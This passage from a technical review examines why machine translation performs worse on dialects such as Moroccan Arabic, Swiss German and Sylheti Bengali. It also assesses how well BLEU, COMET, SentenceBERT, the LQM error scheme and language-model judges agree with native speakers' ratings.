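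GPT-5 was also the automatic judge in this study, which makes its ratings of its own translations doubtful. It gave them 4.5 out of 5 overall and gave the human dialect translations 3.9. For correct use of the dialect, it rated its own translations 4.7 and those by native speakers 4.3. GPT-5 may sometimes translate more faithfully than a person who was trying to make a dialogue sound natural, but these ratings are weak evidence on whether people in Morocco would accept its Moroccan Arabic.

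## Correlations and training experiments on the causes of the gap

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the dialect gap: the dialect differs too much from the standard, systems have seen too little of it in training, its writers have no fixed spelling, or users have no way to request it. In the 2023 audit, Kantharuban and colleagues correlated score ratios with facts about each dialect and its speakers. They and others also trained systems on dialect text and measured how scores changed. These experiments are better evidence of cause than the correlations because the researchers control what changes.

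### Wealth, population and vocabulary

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means two quantities have little linear relation. The table gives the coefficients Kantharuban and colleagues found between score ratios and five properties. An asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no relation. The human development index is the United Nations' measure of education, health and living standards.

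| Property | Into the dialect | Out of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| GDP per person | 0.16 | 0.31* |
| Population | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Human development index | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.48* | 0.69* |

Lexical similarity measures how far a dialect shares its commonest words with the best-scoring variety of the language, which is usually the standard. The researchers ranked the 100 commonest words in each variety's test sentences and compared the two rankings with Spearman's formula:

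$$s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is 100 and *dᵢ* is the difference between a word's two ranks. A word missing from one list gets rank 101 in that list.

In a made-up example, the five most common words in the Standard German text are *in, und, ich, ist, nicht*, and those in the Swiss German text are *und, in, isch, ich, nöd*.

| Standard word | Standard rank | Swiss German rank | d² |
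|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| und | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ich | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ist | 4 | missing, so 6 | 4 |
| nicht | 5 | missing, so 6 | 1 |

The squares add up to 8, so the similarity is 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24), or 0.6. *Isch* is only the Swiss form of *ist*, but the formula counts it as a different word. If it counted as the same word, the similarity would be 0.75. The measure therefore combines differences in vocabulary, pronunciation and spelling. With 100 words, losing the most common one lowers the similarity by 0.06, while losing the hundredth most common makes almost no difference.

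Only lexical similarity is clearly related to the score ratio. If the coefficients are right, it accounts for about half of the variation in translation out of the dialect (0.69² is 0.48) and about a quarter in translation into it. This is consistent with the geographical pattern in CODET, where varieties close to the standard score higher. It is also consistent with the audit's separate speech recognition tests, in which systems made fewer extra errors on dialects with more familiar vocabulary.

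The paper's text and table disagree on three points. Kantharuban and colleagues write that lexical similarity correlates more strongly with translation into the dialect, but the table shows a higher correlation for translation out of it. The text and table conflict in the same way on GDP. The text also says that GDP per person has no effect on translation, although the table marks a correlation of 0.31 as significant. If the table's column headings were swapped by mistake, that would explain the first two discrepancies but not the third.

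BLEU scores for translation into the dialect mostly reflect how much its written form overlaps with the standard. Lexical similarity measures nearly the same thing, so the two are almost certain to correlate in that direction. Translation out of the dialect is the better test of whether lexical similarity helps explain the gap, so it matters whether the coefficient for that direction is 0.69 or 0.48.

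The asterisks also make the results look firmer than they are. In the usual test, a correlation of 0.31 needs about 41 data points to be significant, but the audit has only 30 varieties. The researchers presumably counted each variety once per system. The three scores for Tunisian Arabic, for example, are not independent, because all three systems translated from the same dialect. More than half of the varieties are Arabic, so the coefficients mostly describe differences between Arab countries. Oman and Saudi Arabia are fairly rich, and their test sentences are close to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). That alone could produce a weak correlation with GDP per person.

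Money could still matter despite the weak results for wealth and population. The figures are national, and the researchers had none for groups such as Kven or Vernacular Malay speakers. The score ratio can also be close to 100% when systems translate every variety of a poor country's language badly.

### An early Swiss German system

*Machine Translation of Low-Resource Spoken Dialects* (Honnet, Popescu-Belis and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect of dialect distance more directly, because the developers knew which dialect their system had learned. The system translated Swiss German into Standard German. It was trained mainly on 2,667 sentences from a novel in the dialect of Bern, along with two small dictionaries. The developers had too little text for a neural system, so they used a statistical one, an older type that learns translations of short word sequences.

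The table gives BLEU scores for the system alone and with an extra neural model that rewrote unknown words letter by letter.

| Test text | Sentences | System alone | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, same novel | 183 | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Bern, Wikipedia | 67 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Zurich, Wikipedia | 50 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Valais, radio | 50 | 10.7 | 22.9 |
| Bern, Bible | 126 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The scores reported by Honnet and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that similarity of region matters more than similarity of topic. Moving from the novel to Wikipedia within Bernese lowers the score by 11 points, while moving from Bern to Zurich within Wikipedia lowers it by 5. The Valais text differs from the training text in both dialect and genre, so either could explain its low score. The Bible excerpts score lowest even though they are in Bernese, but this is partly an artefact of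 the reference, which often words a verse differently because the Bernese and German Bibles are separate translations. With one Wikipedia article per dialect, the test can show that translation gets worse when a text differs from the training text, but not whether region or topic matters more.

The rewriting model handled spelling variation, such as *chlyni*, *chliini*, *chline*, *chli* or *chlii* for *kleine* ("small"). Hand-written rules, such as changing *scht* to *st* so that *Angscht* becomes *Angst*, raised the Valais score by 1.5 points, while the neural model raised it by 12.

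Spelling alone probably does not explain that gain. The neural model was trained on about 40,800 word pairs from interviews across German-speaking Switzerland, so it also added information about other dialects. If inconsistent spelling had been the main obstacle, the score on Bernese Wikipedia should have risen a lot too, but it rose by only 1.3 points.

### Training on more dialect text

In the audit's own training experiment, Kantharuban and colleagues trained NLLB and OPUS-MT further on Vernacular Malay and Low German. They tried 30 amounts of text, drew three samples of each amount, and trained three times on each sample with different random seeds, for a total of 270 runs per system, dialect and translation direction. This repetition guards against a lucky sample.

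A small amount of training text closed the gap completely in some settings but brought only a marginal gain in others. OPUS-MT improved steeply with the first Vernacular Malay training examples, while NLLB improved little. OPUS-MT also got better at translating from Low German but stayed poor at translating into it.

Part of the variation may come from how well each system performed before training. OPUS-MT started far behind NLLB on Vernacular Malay, so it had more room to improve. The failure on translation into Low German is harder to explain, because *opus-mt-en-nds* learned to write the dialect from little text. The audit's result may reflect the model or label it started from more than the dialect.

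Bhuiyan, Rahman and Masum (2025), in *BhasaBodh*, also got different results from the same data when they trained two multilingual models, NLLB and mBART-50, on fewer than 980 sentences each for the Bengali dialects of Chittagong and Sylhet. For translation between the two dialects, mBART-50 scored 74 BLEU and NLLB scored 63. From English into Standard Bengali, NLLB scored 66 and mBART-50 scored 49. The comparison is rough because the two models had test sets of different sizes, about 200 and 100 sentences.

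The AlexandriaX competition provides a cleaner test of the effect of missing data. Its training and development material contained no Libyan or Sudanese Arabic, but the organisers had released a public test set with examples of both. For the restricted track, the winning team, Thakaa, trained an add-on to its three-billion-parameter model on data that included these examples, and used it only for those two dialects. Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues (2026) report in *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* that the score for Libyan rose from 21.85 to 26.72 spBLEU and the score for Sudanese from 22.29 to 28.17. Scores for the other eleven dialects did not change, and the average over all 13 rose from 29.59 to 30.42.

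More training of any kind can improve a model, so the team also trained one version with the new examples and, as a control, another with an equal number of repeated old ones.

| Training data | Libyan | Sudanese | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20.96 | 21.44 | 30.69 |
| Plus repeated examples | 20.89 | 21.80 | 30.51 |
| Plus new Libyan and Sudanese examples | 26.79 | 27.81 | 30.63 |
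| Plus new examples for all 13 dialects | 27.30 | 27.58 | 31.03 |

Repetition made almost no difference, so the gain came from the new examples. Libyan and Sudanese went from about 9.5 points below the average of the other dialects to about 3.3 below. If the public test set has the same proportions as the hidden one, this improvement took roughly 2,200 turns of conversation. New examples for dialects already in the training data added only about 0.3 points on average. Someone collecting data on a fixed budget would therefore do better to cover a missing dialect than to add to one that already has thousands of examples.

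It is uncertain how much of the gain a Libyan reader would notice. The new examples came from the same project as the hidden test, and Alamr and colleagues warn that a higher score may reflect one translator's wording instead of more authentic dialect. The same doubt applies to results on the development set, where Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 24.0 without training on Alexandria and the three-billion-parameter NileChat scored 29.9 after training on it. A more thorough search for the best output, which added almost four points to a similar NileChat system, explains part of that lead. Training on the wording of the project's translators may explain some of the rest.

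Text from outside the project helped much less. When the Rosetta team added MADAR and PADIC, another collection of Arabic dialects, scores for Libyan and Moroccan rose but the overall score fell, according to El Mekki and colleagues. The LahjaMT team used outside data only for Libyan and Sudanese and gained 1.4 and 1.7 points on them, less than a third of Thakaa's gains. MADAR's short travel phrases are unlike Alexandria's conversations, so text in the right dialect may be of limited use when the genre doesn't match, as in the Swiss experiment.

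### Synthetic dialect text

Most dialects have no collection like Alexandria, and even large efforts depend on a few books. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025) presents 9,852 sentence pairs in standard Ukrainian and Hutsul, a dialect of the Carpathians, with a significant part of them taken from one novel. Several groups have therefore tried to generate dialect text automatically.

In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) altered standard text to resemble an unknown dialect. Their program changes sounds, word endings and common grammatical words by rules that imitate how related languages diverge. For example, it turned the Italian *Paul accetta con riluttanza* ("Paul reluctantly accepts") into *Paul acceddu gen riluttanza*. They paired the altered text with the original English translations and trained a translation model on 100,000 of these pairs, which covered many artificial dialects but no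 real ones.

They also tried the reverse, replacing the dialect's function words (such as "with", "the" and "and") with their standard equivalents before translation, without training the model. The table gives the results for M2M-100, an older Meta translation model, on varieties where its translations into English scored below 25 BLEU.

| Group (varieties) | BLEU before | Trained on plain standard text | Trained on random changes | Trained on dialect-like changes | Function words replaced |
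|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (6) | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +11.5 | +8.0 |
| Indic (4) | 12.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +5.4 | +12.0 |
| Turkic (4) | 5.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Austronesian (9) | 10.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Arabic (7) | 20.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

Replacing function words gives the best direct evidence that distance from the standard causes part of the gap, because it moves the text closer to the standard without changing the model. The Indic varieties gained 12 points this way, even though the word lists were poor. In a check of four languages, only about 57% of the function-word translations were right. The Romance result shows that realistic changes matter, since random ones did almost nothing. Many of these varieties, such as Sicilian and Maithili, count as separate languages, so the gains may not carry over to milder dialects.

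Arabic gained least from the dialect-like training. Bafna and colleagues suggest that Arabic spelling often hides differences in pronunciation, so written dialects differ from MSA mainly in vocabulary, grammar and formality, which their program imitates poorly or not at all. Their test texts also came from FLORES, whose dialect versions are unusually close to MSA. On an automatic measure of dialectness, these texts averaged 28%, compared with 59% for MADAR phrases in the same varieties. The gains seem largest for varieties at a moderate distance from the standard, because very close varieties have little gap to remove and very distant ones have too many unrelated words.

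Language models can also write dialect text for training. In *Bi-Text Mining Across German Dialects*, Wang, Plank and Litschko (2026) had GPT-4o translate Standard German sentences into Low German, Bavarian and Alemannic, the group that includes Swiss German. They used about 27,000 pairs to train four models that match sentences by meaning, then tested whether the models could find the Standard German translation of a dialect sentence among 100,000 candidates. On average, the models ranked the right translation first for 79% of Low German sentences, up from 44%, and for 76% of Alemannic sentences, up from 37%. Training on text with Bavarian words substituted from a dictionary gave much smaller gains, to 51% for Low German and 44% for Alemannic.

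Matching sentences is easier than translating them, so these results do not show that a translation system would improve as much. The Bavarian gain, from 57% to 88%, is less convincing because 910 of the 1,000 Bavarian test sentences were themselves machine-made. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of Bavarian words in a test with 39 sentences. Accuracy stayed high until about 60% of the words were Bavarian and then fell, most steeply for models not trained on GPT-4o's text. Apparently, a model that handles the dialect poorly can still match sentences that contain enough familiar words.

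Synthetic text has a mixed record in translation. de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, found that even noisy text from a language model can substantially improve translation for languages with little data, though they did not study dialects specifically. In AlexandriaX, synthetic and other outside data did not improve the Charles University team's best single model. It was already trained on thousands of real examples for most of the dialects, so synthetic text had less to add.

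### Labels and spelling

Naming the dialect in the prompt greatly improved GPT-4.1-mini's scores on the MADAR phrases. Alamr and colleagues found a similar effect within Oman, where Alexandria's translators wrote in three local dialects: Al-Wafi, Rustaqi and Suri. They trained two copies of a model on the same 6,280 Omani examples, labelling every example "Omani Arabic" for one copy and using each example's local dialect label for the other.

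The copy with the general label scored 28.8 spBLEU. The copy with local labels scored 28.5 when the prompt asked only for Omani Arabic and 34.1 when it named the local dialect. With the same text, using precise labels in both training and prompts raised the score by over five points. Better labels probably account for most of Thakaa's nine-point lead over the Prague team on Omani. Some of the gain may again come from translators' personal habits, because a local label can also narrow down who wrote the reference.

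The effect of non-standardized spelling is harder to isolate because few experiments change only the spelling. Bhuiyan and colleagues came close by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write Bengali in Latin letters, as many people do in chats. After training, mBART-50 converted this text to Standard Bengali with a BLEU score of 87, which the researchers attribute partly to Gemini's uniform spelling. In a check of 20 sentences, two native speakers' versions scored only 57 BLEU against Gemini's for Sylhet and 80 for Chittagong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that spelling differences can lower BLEU by dozens of points even when a reader would see little wrong.

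### Weighing the explanations

Distance from the standard and missing training data partly overlap as explanations, because distance matters most when a system has been trained only on the standard. The two can still be separated in AlexandriaX, where the organisers' baseline scored higher on Libyan and Sudanese, for which it had no training examples, than on Moroccan and Mauritanian, for which it had thousands. Differences between the references may explain some of this, but another plausible reason is that Libyan and Sudanese resemble dialects the model had been trained on. If so, distance from all the training text, including text in other dialects, predicts scores better than distance from the standard alone.

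For translation out of the dialect, the evidence favours this combination of distance and missing data. Labels matter little there because the output is ordinary English, and a system can learn unfamiliar spellings from more text. For translation into the dialect, the first problem is a missing label. Without one, extra training text may never affect the output. Once a system does write the dialect, more examples can improve its vocabulary and grammar, but BLEU will still penalise a correct word that is spelled differently in the reference translation.

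## Studies that check BLEU against human judgement

BLEU penalises a correct word that the reference spells differently, so it is more reliable for translation out of a dialect than into one. Translation out of the dialect produces English, which has standard spelling, but two people translating into a dialect without fixed spelling can choose the same words in the same order and still spell some of them differently. Several studies have compared automatic scores with native speakers' ratings to find out how much this matters.

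### A wrong translation that beats a correct one

Aepli and colleagues give three Swiss German sentences that show the problem:

- A: *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde.*
- B: *Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde.*
- C: *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde.*

A and B are machine translations of the same English sentence, and native speakers rated both as perfect. Both mean "Six members of staff have been treated for injuries", and they differ only in the spelling of three words. The researchers made C by changing one word of A, so that the staff "were punished" instead of treated.

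Suppose A is the reference. With the full stop counted as a word, all three sentences have eight words, so there is no brevity penalty and only the n-gram matches affect the score.

| n | n-grams in each sentence | Matches in B (correct) | Matches in C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The scores are

$$\text{BLEU}(B) = 100 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{8} \cdot \tfrac{3}{7} \cdot \tfrac{2}{6} \cdot \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 36.6$$

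$$\text{BLEU}(C) = 100 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{5}{7} \cdot \tfrac{3}{6} \cdot \tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 59.5$$

The wrong translation scores 23 points higher than the correct one. C has a single mismatch, while B has three.

The ranking also depends on whose spelling the reference follows. If B is the reference, A again scores 36.6, but C now differs from the reference in four words and shares no three-word sequence with it, so it scores zero. BLEU then ranks the same two translations correctly.

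This error could not occur in translation into English. A system that understood A and B would translate both into the same English sentence, and a system that wrote "punished" would lose points. A correct translation could still lose points for using "employees" instead of "members of staff", but that risk is the same whether the source is Swiss German or Standard German.

### Ratings of Swiss German systems

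Aepli and colleagues also tested BLEU on 1,997 English news sentences, since one example cannot show how often it goes wrong. One translator wrote references in the dialect of Bern and another in the dialect of Zurich. Ten systems translated the same sentences into each dialect. Nine were neural models from the Swiss company Textshuttle, and the tenth applied hand-written rules, word by word, to the human Standard German translation. Native speakers of each dialect then rated the outputs on a continuous scale. They saw the English source but not the reference, so they could not judge an output by its similarity to the reference.

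The table compares these ratings with several automatic scores. The second column gives the share of system pairs that each score ranked in the same order as the raters, counting only pairs where the raters saw a clear difference. The next two columns give correlations, first for whole systems and then for single sentences. The last column gives the pass rate on a set of triples like A, B and C. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Bern and the second for Zurich.

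| Score | System pairs ranked correctly | Correlation, systems | Correlation, sentences | Triples passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74% | 0.73, 0.59 | 0.14, 0.16 | 14%, 19% |
| chrF | 75% | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.08, 0.08 | 12%, 15% |
| COMET (2020) | 77% | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.21, 0.23 | 25%, 30% |
| COMET (2022) | 77% | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.18, 0.21 | 24%, 31% |
| COMET with added Swiss German | 79% | 0.91, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.32 | 32%, 35% |
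| The same without a reference | 84% | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.26, 0.28 | 29%, 30% |

The paper calls the chrF row chrF++, but the software settings it prints are those of plain chrF. The score does slightly better than BLEU for whole systems but worse on single sentences, even though a character-based score should cope better with *wäge* and *wäg*.

BLEU is usable but not reliable for comparing whole systems. It ranks about three in four pairs of systems correctly, where guessing would get half. The printed percentages fit a total of 77 pairs, of which BLEU ranked 57 correctly and the standard versions of COMET 59, only two more. These figures may overstate the metrics' accuracy, because the researchers picked systems they expected to differ noticeably instead of the nine best ones, and large differences are easier to detect.

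For single sentences, where spelling mismatches have little chance to cancel out, no existing score is of much use.

The test with triples is strict. The reference is the separate human translation, and with $s$ for a sentence's score, a metric passes only if

$$|s_A - s_B| < \min(s_A, s_B) - s_C$$

A triple passes if C scores below both correct translations, and by more than those two differ from each other. Under this formula, random scores would pass about 17% of triples, because C would come last one time in three, and the gap between C and the next score would be the larger one in half of those cases. Aepli and colleagues instead put chance at 50%, and point out that even the best metric stays far below that. BLEU's results are close to 17%, and COMET's are somewhat better.

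The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to improve the metrics. The researchers further trained COMET's underlying language model on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web before training it on human ratings. The version without a reference compares the translation only with the English source, so a translation can't lose points for spelling a word differently from the reference translator. When the researchers also added random typing errors to its training data, this version ranked 90% of the system pairs correctly. However, the extra Swiss German training made the metrics worse for other languages, and few dialects have half a million sentences online.

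### Robustness and awareness

A metric that ignored the difference between A and B would solve the spelling problem, but it might also ignore the difference between Swiss German and Standard German, and then it could not detect a system that wrote the wrong variety. *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) defines the two requirements separately. A metric is dialect-robust if it gives two translations with the same meaning the same score, whichever dialect they are in. It is dialect-aware if a user can specify the intended dialect and the metric then scores a translation in that dialect at least as high as an equivalent one in another.

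The researchers test robustness by comparing two kinds of small edit. For example, they change the American English phrase "as recently as April" into the Indian English "recently only in April", which keeps the meaning, and into "as recently as May", which doesn't. Requiring a metric to score both dialects equally would be too strict in practice, so they check only whether it scores the dialect edit higher than the change of meaning. A metric that fails this test is not robust, but one that passes might still fail on subtler changes.

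Sun and colleagues ran such tests on English, Portuguese and Mandarin. Several leading metrics often preferred a sentence with the wrong meaning in the expected dialect to one with the right meaning in another dialect. Most of the varieties tested were standards with settled spelling, so a lack of fixed spelling cannot fully explain the problem. Sun and colleagues also trained a metric to recognise a sentence's regional variety before training it on human ratings. This made the metric more robust to dialect differences without weakening its agreement with human raters on ordinary translation tests.

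BLEU is neither dialect-robust nor dialect-aware. It scores output in the dialect higher only because the reference is in that dialect, and it combines errors of meaning, dialect and spelling in one number.

A different approach is to measure the choice of dialect separately. Riley, Dozat and colleagues (2022), in *FRMT*, did this for translation from English into Brazilian and European Portuguese and into the Mandarin of mainland China and Taiwan. They collected English words whose best translation depends on the region, such as "bus", which is *ônibus* in Brazil and *autocarro* in Portugal. A system's lexical accuracy is

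$$\text{LA} = \frac{N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{match}} + N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

where the two counts are the sentences that contain the right region's word and those that contain the other region's. If a system asked for European Portuguese writes *autocarro* in 40 sentences and *ônibus* in 10, its lexical accuracy is 80%.

The measure is easy to calculate and understand, but it covers only 18 word pairs in Portuguese and 13 in Mandarin. It also leaves out any sentence that contains neither word, so mistranslating "bus" as "train" would not lower a system's score. Riley and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement, since a system that fails it has clearly not learned the regional variety. Aepli and colleagues note that it would be much harder to use for Swiss German, because the word list would have to include every spelling that people use.

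Riley and colleagues also had professional raters mark errors in ten-sentence passages. The correlation with these ratings was 0.58 for BLEU, 0.48 for chrF and 0.65 for BLEURT, which, like COMET, is a neural metric trained on human ratings. BLEU's 0.58 is not directly comparable with the 0.14 to 0.16 for single Swiss German sentences, because those figures use a different kind of correlation. Measured that way, BLEU's correlation was 0.45. The longer passages explain part of the remaining difference, and the fixed spelling of Portuguese and Mandarin probably explains another part.

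### One hundred Egyptian sentences

In Arabic, systems more often fail by writing Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) when the user asks for a dialect. Jon and colleagues had four of their 17 models rated on the first 100 sentences of an Egyptian test file, with separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and dialectness. The table also gives the number of errors in the same sentences.

| Model | Accuracy | Dialectness | Mean | Errors of dialect | Other errors |
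|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 (70 billion parameters) | 94.6 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 7 | 21 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 | 90.1 | 37 | 32 |
| EuroLLM | 93.0 | 36.4 | 64.7 | 69 | 25 |

EuroLLM's translations were almost as accurate as those of the best models, but most were in MSA, so they would help an Egyptian understand an English text but would not suit a company that wanted its app to sound Egyptian.

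BLEU and chrF both agreed well with the mean of the two human scores, accuracy and dialectness. Nearly all the variation in that mean comes from dialectness, because the four accuracy scores lie within 3.3 points of one another while the dialectness scores differ by as much as 62. The agreement therefore suggests that BLEU can detect whether a system writes Egyptian, but it does not establish whether BLEU can tell an accurate Egyptian translation from an inaccurate one.

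The sample also has only four systems, so a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant by the usual test. One of the four, EuroLLM, is an extreme case, so any metric that gave it a low score would have correlated well with human judgement. Jon and colleagues call for more data before anyone relies on the result.

COMET did badly on the same sentences because it tends to score MSA above correct Egyptian. The user cannot specify the target variety, and adding a reference in the right dialect only partly corrected the bias. COMET did better than BLEU in the Swiss German study, probably because the systems there were all built to write Swiss German and differed mainly in how well they did it, whereas the models in the Egyptian sample differed mainly in whether they wrote the dialect at all. COMET is therefore a poor test of whether a system writes the dialect, though it is a reasonable choice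 for comparing systems that do.

Some differences don't show up in any automatic score. English often leaves open whether a speaker is a man or a woman, but Arabic usually requires a masculine or feminine form. Three of the models used masculine forms by default, while Command R often used feminine ones. Where the reference is masculine, BLEU counts the feminine form as an error, even though the English allows both.

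### Similarity of meaning in the 2023 audit

The second measure in the audit by Kantharuban and colleagues was SentenceBERT, a neural model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The more similar the lists for the output and the reference, the closer the score is to 1. The table shows both measures for Google's translations from English, with each dialect's score as a percentage of the standard variety's.

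| Into | BLEU | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 22.1 | 0.890 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 4.8 (22%) | 0.832 (93%) |
| Moroccan Arabic | 2.9 (13%) | 0.799 (90%) |
| Tunisian Arabic | 2.1 (9%) | 0.787 (88%) |
| Standard German | 51.0 | 0.857 |
| Swiss German | 2.9 (6%) | 0.573 (67%) |
| Low German | 1.8 (3%) | 0.494 (58%) |

Across all 15 Arabic dialects, Google's scores average 25% of its MSA score on BLEU but 90% on SentenceBERT. If the SentenceBERT figure is right, the translations preserved most of the meaning and the BLEU gap greatly exaggerates the loss. This would fit the view that Google was writing good MSA. But it also means that SentenceBERT scores hardly depend on whether an Arabic translation is in the dialect, so they are unsuitable for measuring dialectness.

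The high Arabic similarity scores are not strong evidence that the translations preserved the meaning, either. OPUS-MT averages only 2 BLEU into the same dialects, yet its average similarity is 0.77, close to Google's 0.80. Either OPUS-MT's Arabic is much better than its BLEU scores suggest, or SentenceBERT gives fairly high scores to any two Arabic sentences of a similar kind. Scores for deliberately mismatched sentences would help to decide between the two, but the audit does not include any.

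German shows the opposite problem. Google probably produced correct Standard German when asked for Low German, so the meaning should have matched the reference, but the SentenceBERT similarity is only 0.49. The likely cause is that SentenceBERT represents Low German poorly, which prevents it from accurately comparing the output's meaning with the reference's.

When systems translate from a dialect into English, the output and the reference are both in English, and BLEU and SentenceBERT mostly agree. Google's score for Moroccan is 41% of its MSA score on BLEU and 71% on SentenceBERT. These percentages differ because the scales do, but the rankings are similar. OPUS-MT is the best of the three systems on Low German by both measures, with a SentenceBERT score of 0.68, against 0.62 for NLLB and 0.53 for Google. NLLB beats Google on 14 of the 15 Arabic dialects on BLEU and on 12 on SentenceBERT,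 where its lead is wide for Moroccan and Tunisian. This agreement makes it unlikely that these findings are artefacts of BLEU.

### Errors by type

The most detailed human evidence comes from Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*. They began with an established scheme in which raters mark each error in a translation and give it a type, but found that 60% of the errors in dialect translation ended up under the general label "mistranslation". Their own scheme, Linguistically Motivated Multidimensional Quality Metrics (LQM), sorts errors into six levels:

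- sociolinguistics, such as writing MSA or the wrong dialect
- pragmatics, such as a mishandled proverb or form of address
- semantics, meaning errors in the content itself
- morphosyntax, or grammar
- orthography, or spelling and punctuation
- graphetics, such as garbled characters

Raters accepted any dialect spelling that native speakers commonly use in messages and on social media, which removes the penalty that BLEU imposes.

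Each error also has a severity of 1 (minor), 5 (major) or 25 (critical). A translation starts with 100 points and loses $100 \times S/W$, where $S$ is the sum of its severities and $W$ is its number of words. The minimum score is zero. A ten-word sentence with one minor and one major error loses 60 points and scores 40. A single critical error reduces the score of any sentence of up to 25 words to zero.

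The researchers applied the scheme to six language models and television dialogues in seven Arabic dialects. Raters marked 6,113 errors. In translation into English, 68% to 92% of the errors were semantic, depending on the dialect. In translation into the dialect, the share of sociolinguistic errors ranged from 40% for Moroccan and Egyptian to 82% for Mauritanian. A gap in BLEU therefore tends to reflect lost meaning when translating into English and, to a large extent, use of the wrong variety when translating into the dialect.

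Magdy and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.29 between spBLEU and the LQM scores, so one explains about 8% of the variation in the other. However, they calculated spBLEU by sentence, and BLEU is least reliable for single sentences. The averages they report for each model and dialect agree much better, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7 in both directions. On this evidence, BLEU is no more accurate for translation out of the dialect than into it. The models differ less in quality when they translate into English, though, and this smaller range lowers the correlation in that direction.

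The agreement also depends heavily on the dialect. The next table gives both scores for translation into three of them.

| Model | Moroccan: spBLEU | Moroccan: LQM | Emirati: spBLEU | Emirati: LQM | Mauritanian: spBLEU | Mauritanian: LQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3 | 68.6 | 19.8 | 83.1 | 5.9 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.4 | 51.5 | 17.8 | 82.1 | 4.3 | 38.3 |
| Command A | 10.2 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 72.9 | 1.8 | 41.9 |
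| Gemma (27 billion) | 9.3 | 19.3 | 11.2 | 63.4 | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| Command R7B | 7.0 | 17.0 | 5.9 | 21.9 | 2.6 | 37.4 |
| Fanar (9 billion) | 2.6 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 78.3 | 1.4 | 45.3 |

For Moroccan, spBLEU ranks the six models in the same order as the raters do, and for Egyptian and Palestinian it comes close. It is useless for Mauritanian, where Fanar has the lowest spBLEU but the highest human score. This is understandable, since no model scores above 6 and most errors come from writing the wrong variety. In Emirati, Fanar and Command R7B are almost level on spBLEU, at 5.7 and 5.9, but the raters scored one at 78 and the other at 22.

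Comparisons between dialects are even less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 26.1 spBLEU into Egyptian and 19.8 into Emirati, but human raters gave its Emirati a higher score, at 83 against 72. The Emirati translations may be better, or the Emirati raters may have been more lenient, since different people rated each dialect. When two people annotated the same 377 items, they usually found the same errors but agreed only moderately on severity. Because a critical error is weighted 25 times as heavily as a minor one, such disagreements can change the score substantially.

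Neither LQM nor the Swiss German and Egyptian studies had people rate the same systems' translations into the standard variety. They can show whether BLEU ranks systems correctly within a dialect, but not whether readers would notice a difference in quality when the standard and the dialect are 20 BLEU points apart.

### Language models as judges

Human raters are expensive, and for some dialects they are hard to find. Magdy and colleagues could not find enough qualified speakers to check translations into Jordanian and Yemeni. Many researchers now use a language model instead. It needs no reference translation, so in principle it could be robust to unusual spellings. It could also be aware of dialect, since the prompt can name the one expected.

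Jon and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, score the Egyptian translations from 0 to 100 and told it to take off 50 points if the dialect was completely wrong. Its scores agreed well with the human ratings of the four systems. Some of that agreement follows from the design, because dialectness also makes up half of the human mean. The sample also has the weaknesses already described.

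Nowshin, Porag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection*, rely on such a judge for a much stronger claim. They trained a model to write eight regional varieties of Arabic and compared it with NLLB. NLLB had the higher BLEU score, 13.75 against 8.19, but scored only 1.0 out of 5 for dialectness, against 4.80 for the new model. The researchers call this an "accuracy paradox", in which a system gets a higher BLEU score by ignoring the dialect the user asked for.

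The researchers attribute the BLEU result to the references. Most were in MSA, so a system that wrote MSA was bound to do well. With references in the right dialects, the ranking might have been different. The problem lies more with using references in the wrong variety than with BLEU, since it would affect any score based on word overlap.

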